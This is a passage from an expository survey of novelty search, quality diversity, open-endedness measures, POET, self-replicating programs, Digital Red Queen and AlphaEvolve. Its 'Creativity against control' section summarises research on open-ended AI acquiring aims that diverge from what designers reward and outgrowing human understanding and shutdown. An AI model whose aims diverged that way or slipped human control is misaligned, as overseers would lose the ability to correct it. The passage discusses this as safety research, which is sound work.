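Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions among the current population and an archive of earlier robots, and k was 15. For a simpler example with k = 3, suppose one robot stops in a crowded dead end beside the goal, 1, 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is about 1.3. Another stops in an unexplored corner far from the goal, 20, 25 and 30 units from its neighbours, so its novelty is 25. The second robot scores much higher on novelty, although the first scores higher on fitness because it is closer to the goal.

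The archive keeps the search from returning to places it has already left. A robot entered the archive if its novelty exceeded a threshold, and any robot had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its novelty. The threshold fell by 5% if 2,500 robots passed without one entering, and rose by 20% if more than four entered.

Each method ran 40 times on each maze and tested up to 250,000 robots per run. As a control, a third version picked parents at random.

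| Maze | Selection | Runs solved | Average robots tested before success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Fitness | 40 of 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Random | 21 of 40 | |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Fitness | 3 of 40 | |
| Hard | Random | 4 of 40 | |

On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. The three versions of the algorithm differed only in how they chose parents, so that choice accounts for the difference in their results.

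Novelty search deals with the four-bit trap in a similar way. Suppose we define a string's behaviour as its number of ones. Once the population has plenty of 0000, a string with a single one is new, then a string with two, and so on. If the search always breeds from the newest kind of string it has found, at a mutation rate of 1%, it needs about 215 children on average to reach 1111, compared with 100 million for the population stuck at 0000.

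Lehman and Stanley also tried a harder task, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to walk. Its only sensors detected whether each foot was on the ground. Fitness was based on the distance it covered in 15 seconds, and novelty on where its centre of mass was at each second. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, and those from fitness search averaged 2.88. The best single walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness search covered 6.8. More than 40% of the fitness runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, apparently because falling or lunging forward scores better than an early, clumsy stride.

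### Program trees and random mazes

These experiments evolved neural networks. In *Efficiently Evolving Programs Through The Search For Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2010) applied novelty search to genetic programming, using a deceptive maze and the artificial ant problem that Langdon and Poli had used to study bloat. It did better than ordinary fitness-based search on both problems and evolved smaller trees in every variation they tried.

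The smaller trees make sense if inactive code spreads because it protects a program's behaviour from change. A child that behaves exactly like a good parent does well under fitness selection but poorly under novelty selection, because its behaviour is not new. Inactive code would then be a handicap under novelty selection. This is a guess, since the size comparison alone cannot rule out other explanations. The networks in the maze were also smaller with novelty selection. On the medium map, solutions averaged 25 connections with novelty and 67 with fitness.

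Other researchers found similar results. In *Novelty-Based Fitness Measures in Genetic Programming*, Doucette (2010) tested novelty on mazes and a standard ant trail and, according to Lehman and Stanley, found solutions that worked more generally. Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment with a different evolutionary algorithm. Novelty alone was again the fastest, but combining it with fitness gave more precise solutions.

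Two hand-drawn mazes designed to be deceptive are a narrow basis for a general claim, so Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, generated 360 mazes at random, with shortest routes between 10 and 100 squares. The programs were trees of instructions to move, turn, and test for a wall or the goal ahead. They ran each method ten times on each maze.

Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than fitness-based or random selection, and it gained more from extra generations. But its success rate also fell as the routes got longer. Beyond about 80 squares, none of the methods solved more than a few mazes reliably.

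### A complex function and its stepping stones

The maze experiments show that a goal can be a poor guide, but they reveal little about the intermediate programs on a successful path. An experiment in Avida, the world of self-copying programs in which Ofria tried to stop programs from copying faster, provides an example of such a path. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes the experiment as a test of what selection for intermediate steps contributes to a complex trait.

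In 2003, Richard Lenski, Ofria and colleagues published an Avida experiment on the evolution of a logic function called EQU, which compares two 32-bit numbers and outputs a 1 in every position where their bits agree. Avida's programs had a single logic instruction, NAND, and had to build every other logic function from it. In 50 populations of 3,600 programs, performing EQU multiplied a program's processor speed by 32, and performing any of eight simpler functions multiplied it by between 2 and 16. EQU evolved in 23 of these populations. It never evolved in another 50 populations where it was the only function rewarded.

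When only EQU is rewarded, the landscape is closer to flat than to a trap like the one above, because programs halfway to EQU earn nothing for their progress. The result shows that rewarding only the final goal can fail. It gives less support to dropping rewards, since the populations that succeeded were also rewarded for eight other functions. The researchers chose those eight, although no particular one turned out to be essential.

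In one successful population, Lenski and colleagues traced the line of descent from the original program to the first one that performed EQU. The line had 111 steps, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. Two of the harmful steps cut fitness by more than half. One of those two came directly before the mutation that produced EQU, and that mutation would not have produced EQU without it.

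A successful lineage can include harmful mutations that did not help it succeed. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* points out that most non-neutral mutations in Avida slow a program's copying or stop it altogether, so some are probably carried along by luck. A better way to test whether harmful mutations help is to prevent them. In *Digital Evolution*, a 2003 feature article, Lenski described checking every mutation before it happened and allowing or forbidding it according to its effect, which nobody could do with living organisms. In 2013, Arthur Covert, Lenski and colleagues reported from this kind of experiment that populations allowed harmful mutations reached higher fitness in the long run than those without them, because some of the harmful mutations had been stepping stones. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the mutation rate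 was much higher or lower.

A population can therefore cross small valleys without novelty search if a program damaged by one mutation survives long enough to mutate again. In the four-bit trap, it would have to survive three harmful mutations in a row.

### How much the behaviour measure gives away

Novelty search ignores the goal when it picks parents, but the experimenter still has to decide what counts as behaviour. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's final position. The goal is also a position, so a search that spreads robots over the whole floor will eventually put one on it. A measure based on how often the robot turned left would probably have been useless. Choosing a measure therefore takes knowledge of the task, and Lehman and Stanley accept that the measure has to suit the problem, as a fitness function does.

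They regard the comparison with fitness as fair because both scores depend only on where the robot ends up. But a position consists of two numbers, and fitness reduces them to one, the distance to the goal. When they gave novelty search only that distance, so that two robots equally far from the goal counted as behaving identically, it solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. That was still better than fitness search, which succeeded three times, but most of novelty search's advantage depended on information about where in the maze a robot had stopped.

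The search still worked when the measure of behavior was coarser or more detailed. Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that ended in the same square as identical. With only 16 squares, the search took about three times as long as before but still found solutions. Recording the robot's position 200 times along its route, which gives 400 numbers per robot, hardly affected performance.

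That last result is part of their answer to a second objection, that novelty search will wander for ever if there are too many ways to behave. A robot cannot drive through walls, so most of the 400-number descriptions can never occur. The search also started with small networks, which are mostly capable of simple behaviour. The answer depends on those limits. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could score as novel by driving in slightly different directions across the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and fitness-based search solved it in 2.

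The 40-bit version of the trap has no walls. If behaviour is the whole string, there are about a trillion behaviours, and a search for novelty is no more likely to find the all-ones string than any other. If behaviour is the number of solved blocks, the search leads towards the solution, but choosing that measure requires knowing what a solved block is. Lehman and Stanley have suggested a compromise, which is to count a behaviour as novel only if it meets some minimum requirement, but someone still has to know what that requirement should be.

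A third objection is that many landscapes are not deceptive. If the score in the example were the number of ones, following it would lead directly to 1111, and looking for novelty would waste effort on other strings. Specialists have long disagreed about how common deception is. Lehman and Stanley cite researchers who thought its importance exaggerated, and also Darrell Whitley, who concluded in 1991 that the only challenging problems are those with some degree of deception. Difficulty also depends on the variation operator. An operator that often changes all four bits together, as a language model might when it rewrites a whole passage of code, would make the trap easy to solve.

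The mazes are deceptive partly because Lehman and Stanley measured distance to the goal in a straight line through the walls. If they had measured it along the corridors, a robot in a dead end near the goal would have scored badly. They reply that writing such a fitness function requires already knowing the way. This is easy in a maze, because a person can look at the map, but it may be impossible when nobody knows the intermediate steps.

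Novelty search also doesn't select for better versions of a solution once it has found one. A robot that reaches the goal by an awkward route is as novel as one that takes an efficient route, if both stop in the same place.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality diversity methods bring the score back but restrict where it applies. Programs compete only with others that behave in a similar way. Lehman and Stanley developed one version, novelty search with local competition. The standard algorithm is now MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune described in 2015. It works as follows:

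1. The designer picks one or more features of behaviour and divides their range into cells.
2. The search generates some random programs, runs them, and files each one in the cell that matches its behaviour, together with its score.
3. It picks one of the filled cells at random, copies the program there and mutates the copy.
4. It runs the new program and measures both its behaviour and its score.
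5. If the matching cell is empty, the new program goes in. If not, the cell keeps whichever program has the higher score.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until time runs out.

Two of the four-bit traps in a row show what this changes. The strings have eight bits, the score is the sum of the two blocks, and the cells are the possible numbers of ones. These are the best scores available in each cell:

| Ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
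|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

An ordinary search at 00000000, which scores 6, rejects every one-bit flip. MAP-Elites keeps the string with one 1, although it scores only 5, because its cell was empty. That string is then as likely to become a parent as the one that scores 6. Flipping one more 0 always leads to the next cell, so one-bit flips are enough to fill the whole row. Scores still decide which string each cell keeps. Among the strings with four ones, 11110000 scores 7 and replaces 11001100, which scores 2.

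The result is a collection of good programs of different kinds, which can be useful in itself. In 2015, Antoine Cully, Clune, Mouret and a colleague used MAP-Elites to build a collection of about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk, sorted by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. When they damaged the robot, it tried gaits from the collection that a search for the single best gait would not have kept, and within two minutes it found one that worked.

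Quality diversity addresses the complaint that novelty search never refines its solutions, and it is a sensible precaution when nobody knows whether a landscape is deceptive. It still requires choosing a behaviour measure. Six features with five levels each give 15,625 cells, and ten features with ten levels each give ten billion, far more than most searches could fill. The measure can also misclassify solutions, as in ACES, where misleading comments put puzzles in the wrong cells.

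### Do ambitious objectives mislead?

Lehman and Stanley draw a much larger conclusion from this, and end one paper with the advice that "to achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them". They argue that for most ambitious objectives, measuring distance to the goal is a poor guide because the stepping stones rarely resemble the goal, and that the guidance gets worse as the objective becomes more ambitious.

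Lehman and Stanley draw part of their case from examples outside the laboratory, which are weaker than they sound. Natural evolution produced humans without aiming to, and flatworms, which are among our ancestors, do not look like a step towards us. This does not show how well a search that was aiming for humans would do. Technology and mathematics have no overall goal either, but inventors and mathematicians usually do have objectives. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge this, and attribute the success of such systems to many people pursuing different objectives.

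Picbreeder comes closer to an experiment. Visitors to this website bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of variations, and could continue from pictures that others had published. They produced recognisable faces, cars and butterflies. The immediate ancestors of these pictures mostly looked like something else, and visitors who set out to breed a particular kind of image were often frustrated. Brian Woolley and Stanley then set some of the finished pictures as targets for the same algorithm, and it could not effectively evolve them again.

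This supports the claim about stepping stones quite well. It is less convincing as a comparison of searching with and without a goal, because the two tasks were not equally hard. Picbreeder's visitors succeeded if they found any of the countless pictures that people would recognise and like, while the targeted search had to find one specific picture, which is harder with any method.

The experiments with random mazes give the fairest test, because novelty search and fitness-based search had the same specific goal. They support a narrower claim than the slogan that abandoning an ambitious goal is the way to reach it. Ignoring a score can work far better than following it when the score is deceptive and the behaviours are limited and well chosen. But novelty search also failed as the goals became more difficult. Neither method achieved much on the longest routes, where novelty search's lead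 should have been most useful if the slogan were true.

Lehman and Stanley noticed this and made their thesis more careful. Perhaps a search can either reach a specific goal that is not too ambitious or discover many interesting things that nobody asked for, and no method can be steered all the way to the most ambitious goals. The claim that a search can discover many interesting things also needs evidence. Stanley and colleagues conceded in 2017 that even evolutionary algorithms designed to keep diverging run out of new things fairly quickly.

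## Artificial worlds left to run: does novelty continue?

Artificial worlds with no goal also tend to run out of new things. Standish wrote in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that Tierra and Avida produce a rich variety of programs at first, but that the novelty then dwindles. Many people who watched these worlds had the same impression, but impressions are hard to compare between systems. A world can also keep changing without anything new persisting, so researchers needed a way to distinguish useful novelty from turnover.

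### Counting what lasts

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard published an early version of such a measure in 1992. Their evolutionary activity statistics rest on the idea that selection preserves useful innovations. The researcher chooses which components to track, such as species or distinct programs, and gives each one a counter. At every time step, the counter rises by the number of copies alive, so a program with 5, 20, 40 and 60 copies at four successive steps accumulates an activity of 125.

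Some components last by luck, so the method needs a control. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes it as a neutral shadow, a second run identical to the first but without natural selection. If a program reaches an activity of 125 and a typical program in the shadow reaches 30 in the same time, only the difference of 95 counts as evidence of adaptation.

The full method uses three numbers. Diversity is the number of different components present. Mean cumulative activity is the average total activity per component, after subtracting the neutral part. New activity comes only from components that have recently begun to do better than luck would explain. The third number is needed because a single successful program that never died out would keep raising mean cumulative activity even if nothing new appeared.

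In *Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), Bedau, Snyder and Packard used these numbers to sort evolving systems into three classes, in which adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded. They compared the fossil record of the past 540 million years with Echo, John Holland's model of simple agents competing for resources. Activity grew without bound in the fossil record but not in Echo. Bedau also applied the statistics to Tierra and other artificial worlds, and none of them showed unbounded activity.

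The comparison is uneven because nobody can rerun the history of life without selection, so the fossil record has no neutral shadow. "Unbounded" can only mean that activity was still growing when the record ended. The statistics show that new things keep succeeding, but not whether they are more complex than the old ones or why the process continues.

### Longer programs that do no more

Standish measured complexity directly, by asking how much of a Tierra program matters to what it does. Each position in a program holds one of 32 instructions. If only one of them preserves the program's behaviour, that position counts as a full instruction of complexity. If all 32 do, it counts as nothing. A simple estimate for a program of length ℓ is

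```
complexity ≈ ℓ − (log₃₂ n₁ + log₃₂ n₂ + ... + log₃₂ nℓ)
```

where n₁ is the number of instructions that would work equally well in the first position, and so on. Take a program of ten instructions in which six positions allow no change, three allow anything and one allows two choices. Its complexity is 10 − 3 − 0.2 = 6.8 instructions.

Standish judged whether two programs behaved the same by pairing each with the other programs from the run and comparing the results. The run lasted six billion instructions, with no penalty for length. Programs grew from 80 instructions to 526, but their complexity did not grow. A fuller estimate, which also followed pairs of harmless changes, gave Ray's hand-written ancestor a complexity of 70, and none of the other 25 kinds of program Standish analysed matched it. One that appeared after 3.3 billion instructions was 397 instructions long and had a complexity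 of 34. Most of the added length was inactive code, as in the bloated trees of genetic programming.

These figures depend on what counts as the same behaviour, and they come from one run. Standish later tried a range of mild length penalties in runs of up to ten billion instructions (*The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*). One run produced a program nearly twice as complex as the ancestor within the first 50 million instructions. After 4.1 billion instructions, only simple programs appeared. A well-chosen penalty may help for a while, but this was a pilot study without significance tests.

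Standish also suspected that the random number generator limited complexity. Computers usually generate random numbers with a short deterministic algorithm, which cannot add information to the artificial world, so the world's total complexity has a ceiling. Replacing the algorithm with a source of physical randomness gave slightly higher complexity, but Standish thought the difference was unlikely to be statistically significant. Individual programs may also be the wrong thing to measure. There is little clear evidence that individual organisms have become more complex over the past 540 million years, while the diversity of life has grown enormously.

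Avida's programs did become more complex when researchers rewarded them for a series of computations. That suggests Tierra's programs stopped because there was little more to do in their simple environment. But people had chosen which computations Avida rewarded, and a program that could do all of them would have nothing more to gain.

### What would count as success

Researchers have proposed several other standards. Lisa Soros and Stanley listed four necessary conditions in 2014. Olivier Sigaud and colleagues offered an observer-based definition in 2023, and Hughes, Dennis and colleagues gave a more mathematical one in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024).

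| Standard | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Bedau and colleagues | New components keep spreading and lasting, by more than luck explains |
| Growth in complexity, as Standish measured it | Programs need more and more instructions to do what they do |
| Sigaud and colleagues | However long an observer has watched, something new to that observer is still to come |
| Hughes and colleagues | Outputs keep getting harder to predict, but seeing more of them always helps |

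Soros and Stanley's four conditions are about how a world works. Individuals must meet some minimum standard to reproduce, and new individuals must create new ways of meeting it. Individuals must also control how they interact with the world, and the way the system represents them must not limit how complex they can become. A world could satisfy all four conditions and still stop producing anything new, since they are necessary but may not be sufficient.

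Hughes and colleagues imagine an observer who watches a sequence of outputs, which they call artifacts, and keeps trying to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets both of these conditions:

```
novelty:       for every t and every T > t, some later T′ has  E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]
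learnability:  for every t < t′ < T,  E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]
```

Their test case is a television showing random noise. Every picture is new, so the television might meet Sigaud's definition. But once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the television fails on novelty. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it fails on learnability, because watching earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

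The definition still counts some dull systems as open-ended. One example is a number that goes up or down by 1 at random at every step. The best prediction of its future value is its present value, and the expected squared error equals the number of steps ahead. From step 10, the error is 20 for step 30 and 30 for step 40, so the number is novel. Waiting until step 20 cuts the error for step 30 to 10, so it is also learnable. This continues forever, yet hardly anyone would call it open-ended. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose an error measure that captures what is interesting, and could answer that nobody would choose this one. Whether a system counts as open-ended would then depend largely on that choice. Bedau's neutral shadow handles the example better, because a world without selection would drift just as much.

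The definition also makes open-endedness a matter of degree. A system can be open-ended for a month and then stop being so, as Hughes and colleagues think happened with AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of simulated tasks. They count AlphaGo, the Go program, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that human players could learn from but not anticipate. A researcher who wants something like the biosphere would probably not count a Go program as success.

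### POET makes its own problems

A fixed environment eventually has nothing left to teach, so Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the environments evolve as well. Their agents are simulated two-legged walkers controlled by small neural networks. The environments are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, and then repeats these steps:

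1. At intervals, it creates new courses by randomly changing the obstacles in existing ones. A course can have offspring only if its own walker scores at least 200 on it.
2. It tests a walker on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50, which suggests it is too hard, or above 300, which suggests it is too easy. It gives priority to courses unlike those it already has.
3. It trains each walker on its own course. Each training step tries 512 random variations of the network and moves the network towards those that scored well.
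4. At intervals, it tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it.
5. When there are more than 20 courses, it removes the oldest.

The transfers in step 4 can improve a walker on an easy course by training it on a harder one first. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET created a new course from this one by adding small stumps, and a copy of the walker kept stumbling there until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching walker reached 309 with the same amount of training.

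Wang and colleagues then took five hard courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on them directly. A walker needed 230 points to succeed. The best scores from five attempts at each course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle and stay there. This is another case of deception, because a clumsy attempt to jump scored worse than standing still.

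A more gradual method started on flat ground and made the obstacles harder until they matched the target. It often solved the easier targets but fell well short on the harder ones. The full version of POET solved courses in the hardest category in all three of its runs, but without transfers it solved none. POET compared transferred agents with a course's current agent roughly 19,000 times, and a transferred agent did better in about half of those comparisons.

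The test without transfers is the most convincing because it changes only one part of the method. The other comparisons favour POET in two ways. POET was judged on courses it had already solved, and might have done badly on courses chosen by someone else. The gradual method received only as much training as POET had spent on each solution's direct line of ancestors. That leaves out the training POET was doing on up to 19 other courses at the same time, even though nobody could have known in advance which line would succeed.

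POET's courses are also limited, because a few numbers describe each course and each number has a maximum. Hughes and colleagues consider POET open-ended for a human observer, but expect it to level off once its walkers can handle every possible terrain. Evolving the environment postpones the end of novelty, but the range of possible environments still limits how much novelty can appear.

### Self-copying programs from random bytes

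POET and Tierra both started with something their designers had built. *Computational Life* tested whether self-copying programs could appear without a designed ancestor. Some of its experiments used the Z80 processor, but the main one used BFF, a tiny language in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. It started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. In each round, it joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and cut it in two again. A running program could overwrite itself and its partner, and the experiment did not score the results.

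When a self-copying program takes over, the soup fills with near-identical text, which compresses far more than random bytes do. Takeovers happened within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Even without mutation, they happened in about half the runs. In short runs of 128 rounds, they happened only three times in 1,000, so few takeovers came from a lucky start. The researchers concluded that self-copying programs arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

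Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), whose team included two of the original researchers, reconsidered that conclusion in *BFF*. They had developed a direct test that runs a program next to random bytes five times in succession and checks whether most of it survives copying. This let them detect the first self-copying program before it took over and count how many programs each method had to try.

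| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup wrote shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction was about six times better than uninformed sampling, but random sampling beat interaction by a factor of 11 when simply told to make half the bytes instructions. The last row relies on more knowledge of the language, namely that the byte 64 helps a program start writing exactly at the beginning of its partner. Knierim and colleagues concluded that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* notes that Koza had found self-copying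 programs in Lisp by random search decades earlier.

A self-copying program still cannot spread without interaction. Both methods may also fail to produce self-copying programs in some languages. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest self-copying program the researchers could write took 60 bytes. None appeared spontaneously in billions of executions, even in a variant where a self-copying program could be written in 25 bytes.

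The events after the takeovers matter more for open-endedness. In the Z80 experiment, the first self-copiers used the processor's stack (a temporary storage area), and several variants coexisted. Later, programs using a more efficient instruction for copying blocks of memory usually replaced them. This is novelty, but like much of what happened in Tierra, it consists of better ways to copy. *Computational Life* describes these later stages only through examples and leaves open how much complexity could follow.

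### An arms race that converged

Competition might keep a world interesting, because every improvement gives rivals a new problem. Biologists call this constant pressure to adapt the Red Queen effect. *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (Seoane and Solé, 2019) describes a simple model in which parasites drove their hosts to become more complex, although under some conditions the whole system collapsed.

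In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) set up such a race in Core War, with an LLM writing the programs. The programs, called warriors, share one simulated memory, and each is written to crash the others. At each time step the survivors split a fixed reward, so a warrior gains both by surviving and by eliminating others. In each round, the LLM revises warriors to find one that does well against all earlier champions. MAP-Elites keeps a variety of candidates, sorted by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use.

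Without evolution, a single Core War warrior written by the LLM beat on average 1.7% of 294 warriors written by people. Kumar and colleagues then evolved a separate warrior against each of the 294, and together these beat 89.1% of the human-written warriors. But each evolved warrior was a specialist, and on average could beat or tie with only 27.9% of them.

Kumar and colleagues ran the arms race 96 times from different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. The share that the champions beat or tied rose over the rounds. Champions from different runs also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, but their code stayed as varied as before. The researchers compare this to eyes, which evolved separately in different animals.

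The convergence was weak and visible only in the statistics over many runs. The measure of code was also indirect, because a language model turned each program's text into a list of numbers that may reflect comments and style as well as what the code does. Still, the result goes against the hope that an arms race will keep producing new strategies. Changes within each run also slowed, partly because one more opponent makes less difference when there are already many.

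When warriors faced only the latest champion, they kept changing but often formed cycles in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Runs that used all the earlier champions had 77% fewer of these cycles. A shorter history would have produced more change, but much of it would have repeated old strategies.

No system described here has shown novelty on the scale of the biosphere. As recently as 2025, *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* said that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity.

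### Creativity against control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, considered what would happen if someone did build a world that kept producing new things. They argue that creativity and control are in tension. Instead of turning a goal into a score, as in an ordinary search, the designer of an open-ended search sets up conditions that might lead to something valuable, which is more like regulating an economy than designing a product.

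This leaves two gaps. The conditions may reward something other than what the designer wants, and agents that learn may acquire aims that differ from what the conditions reward. Biological evolution produced the second gap. It rewarded survival and reproduction, but it produced people who feel hunger and sexual desire, and who diet and use contraception. Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard this gap as simply a fault, because much of what people value, such as art and justice, depends on their not devoting everything to reproduction. Closing the gap completely could remove what made the search worthwhile.

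They compare two societies trying to develop a technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, so it may also discover new weapons. The other decides what everyone works on and limits what they can tell each other, so it may discover very little.

Designers still have some influence, because they choose the selection rules and the environment, and people can pick which individuals reproduce. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations. But interventions in whole ecosystems often go badly. People released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, and the toads did great damage without controlling it. Selecting for one visible trait seems much easier than predicting how a change will spread through an ecosystem.

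The artificial worlds can be controlled in similar ways. Ray's processor-time setting controlled how long Tierra's programs became, but not how complex. POET's score limits kept its courses within its walkers' abilities. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested running the same search many times to see how far the results diverge. *Digital Red Queen* ran a similar test and found that the programs' behaviour became more predictable, but their code did not.

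These examples are only weak evidence that open-ended search can be controlled. All of them come from small worlds where novelty levels off, so there is less of it to control. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that limits that work early in a search may stop working as the search changes, so people would have to keep updating them. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations. One of their proposed experiments would measure how much control hinders a search, by running a novelty search that must find as many behaviours as possible without ever testing one that drives a robot into a wall.

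Human choice works only while people understand what they are choosing between. Hughes and colleagues point out that if the outputs become too complex for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for human observers. By their definition, then, a system succeeds only while people can understand it. But it would keep running after they stopped understanding it, so someone would have to notice in time and be able to turn it off.

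## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: a language model as the source of variation

In *Digital Red Queen*, an LLM made the changes to programs that random mutation makes in older systems. Lehman and Stanley, who had developed novelty search, were among the first to try this. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), they and four colleagues used an LLM to vary programs that controlled simulated robots. Clune, who had helped invent MAP-Elites, gave them feedback. Lehman later worked on "language model crossover", in which the examples in a prompt are the parents and the LLM's output is the child.

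Google DeepMind applied the idea to problems with a definite goal in FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes, Alexander Novikov and colleagues built in 2023. FunSearch found new constructions for the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. It also found a new rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. Google DeepMind (2025) calls this the first time that functions written by an LLM helped discover provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem.

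Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described a successor that makes larger changes and needs far fewer attempts.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Programs the LLM writes | Millions | Thousands |
| LLM | Small; a larger one did not help | Leading models; better ones give better results |
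| What the prompt contains | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, instructions and background |
| Testing one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |

For comparison, a genetic programming run of 500 programs over 50 generations tries 25,000.

### One iteration of AlphaEvolve

The user supplies an evaluator and a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The system then repeats these steps:

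1. It takes a parent from its database of programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, any background the user has provided and an instruction to improve the parent.
3. An LLM writes its changes as pairs of passages, the old text and the new text that should replace it. If the program is short, the LLM can rewrite all of it.
4. The system applies the changes and runs the child on a series of tests, starting with easy ones. A child that does badly on these never reaches the expensive ones.
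5. The child goes into the database with its scores and output.

In an example from the paper, the parent is a neural network that classifies images. The LLM doubles the number of processing blocks from three to six and changes the training method elsewhere in the file to prevent the larger network from overfitting. Each edit makes more sense because of the other, and random mutation would hardly ever make both at once.

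AlphaEvolve also varies the prompt. It can choose at random between alternative wordings, and an LLM can suggest new instructions, which evolve in a separate database. Novikov and colleagues used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for most proposals and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, for occasional better ones.

AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with MAP-Elites. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of the features used to keep programs diverse. Novikov and colleagues do not give the exact rules, but OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation, provides one possible version. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, ran OpenEvolve with five islands of at most five programs each. It drew 70% of parents from the top fifth by score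 and 30% from the rest. After every 50 new programs, each island copied its top tenth to its neighbours.

A genetic programming researcher of the 1990s would recognise nearly all of this except the variation operator. In older systems, people designed the mutation and crossover operators by hand, and those operators took no account of what the code was for. An LLM can read a description of the problem. Its changes usually produce a program that runs, but so did many of the random edits that Schulte and colleagues made to existing software. Few random edits improve a program, though, whereas an LLM can aim for an improvement. It can also reuse an idea from another program in the prompt without copying its code, which subtree crossover cannot do.

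### Matrices, spheres and data centres

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Using his method twice on 4 × 4 matrices, first on blocks and then inside them, takes 7 × 7 = 49. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they do not work on blocks of larger matrices as Strassen's does. Among methods that do, none had used fewer than 49 for complex numbers in the 56 years since Strassen's result.

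AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods by numerical optimisation. The evaluator ran each version of the program from many random starting points and scored it on the fewest multiplications it reached and on how often it reached that number. The second score meant that a version could improve its score without setting a new record. The evaluator also rounded every number in a method to the nearest integer or half-integer, so a method that was only approximately right could not pass. The search improved the best known results for 14 sizes of matrix.

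Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems from other areas of mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 equal spheres all touching a central one, and the previous record was 592. It lowered a bound in a problem set by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

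Google used other results in its own computing. In its data centres, a seven-line rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of computing capacity, which would otherwise stand idle. A better way of splitting up a matrix calculation made it 23% faster on average and cut the training time of the Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a chip design, but other design software independently found the same saving.

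In the data centre and matrix projects, Google applied two of the older lessons from the start. It tested the programs on data that the search had not used, and it let AlphaEvolve change only choices that could not make an answer wrong. For example, the job rule ranks only machines that the scheduler has already found suitable, so a bad rule wastes capacity but never sends a job to a machine that cannot run it.

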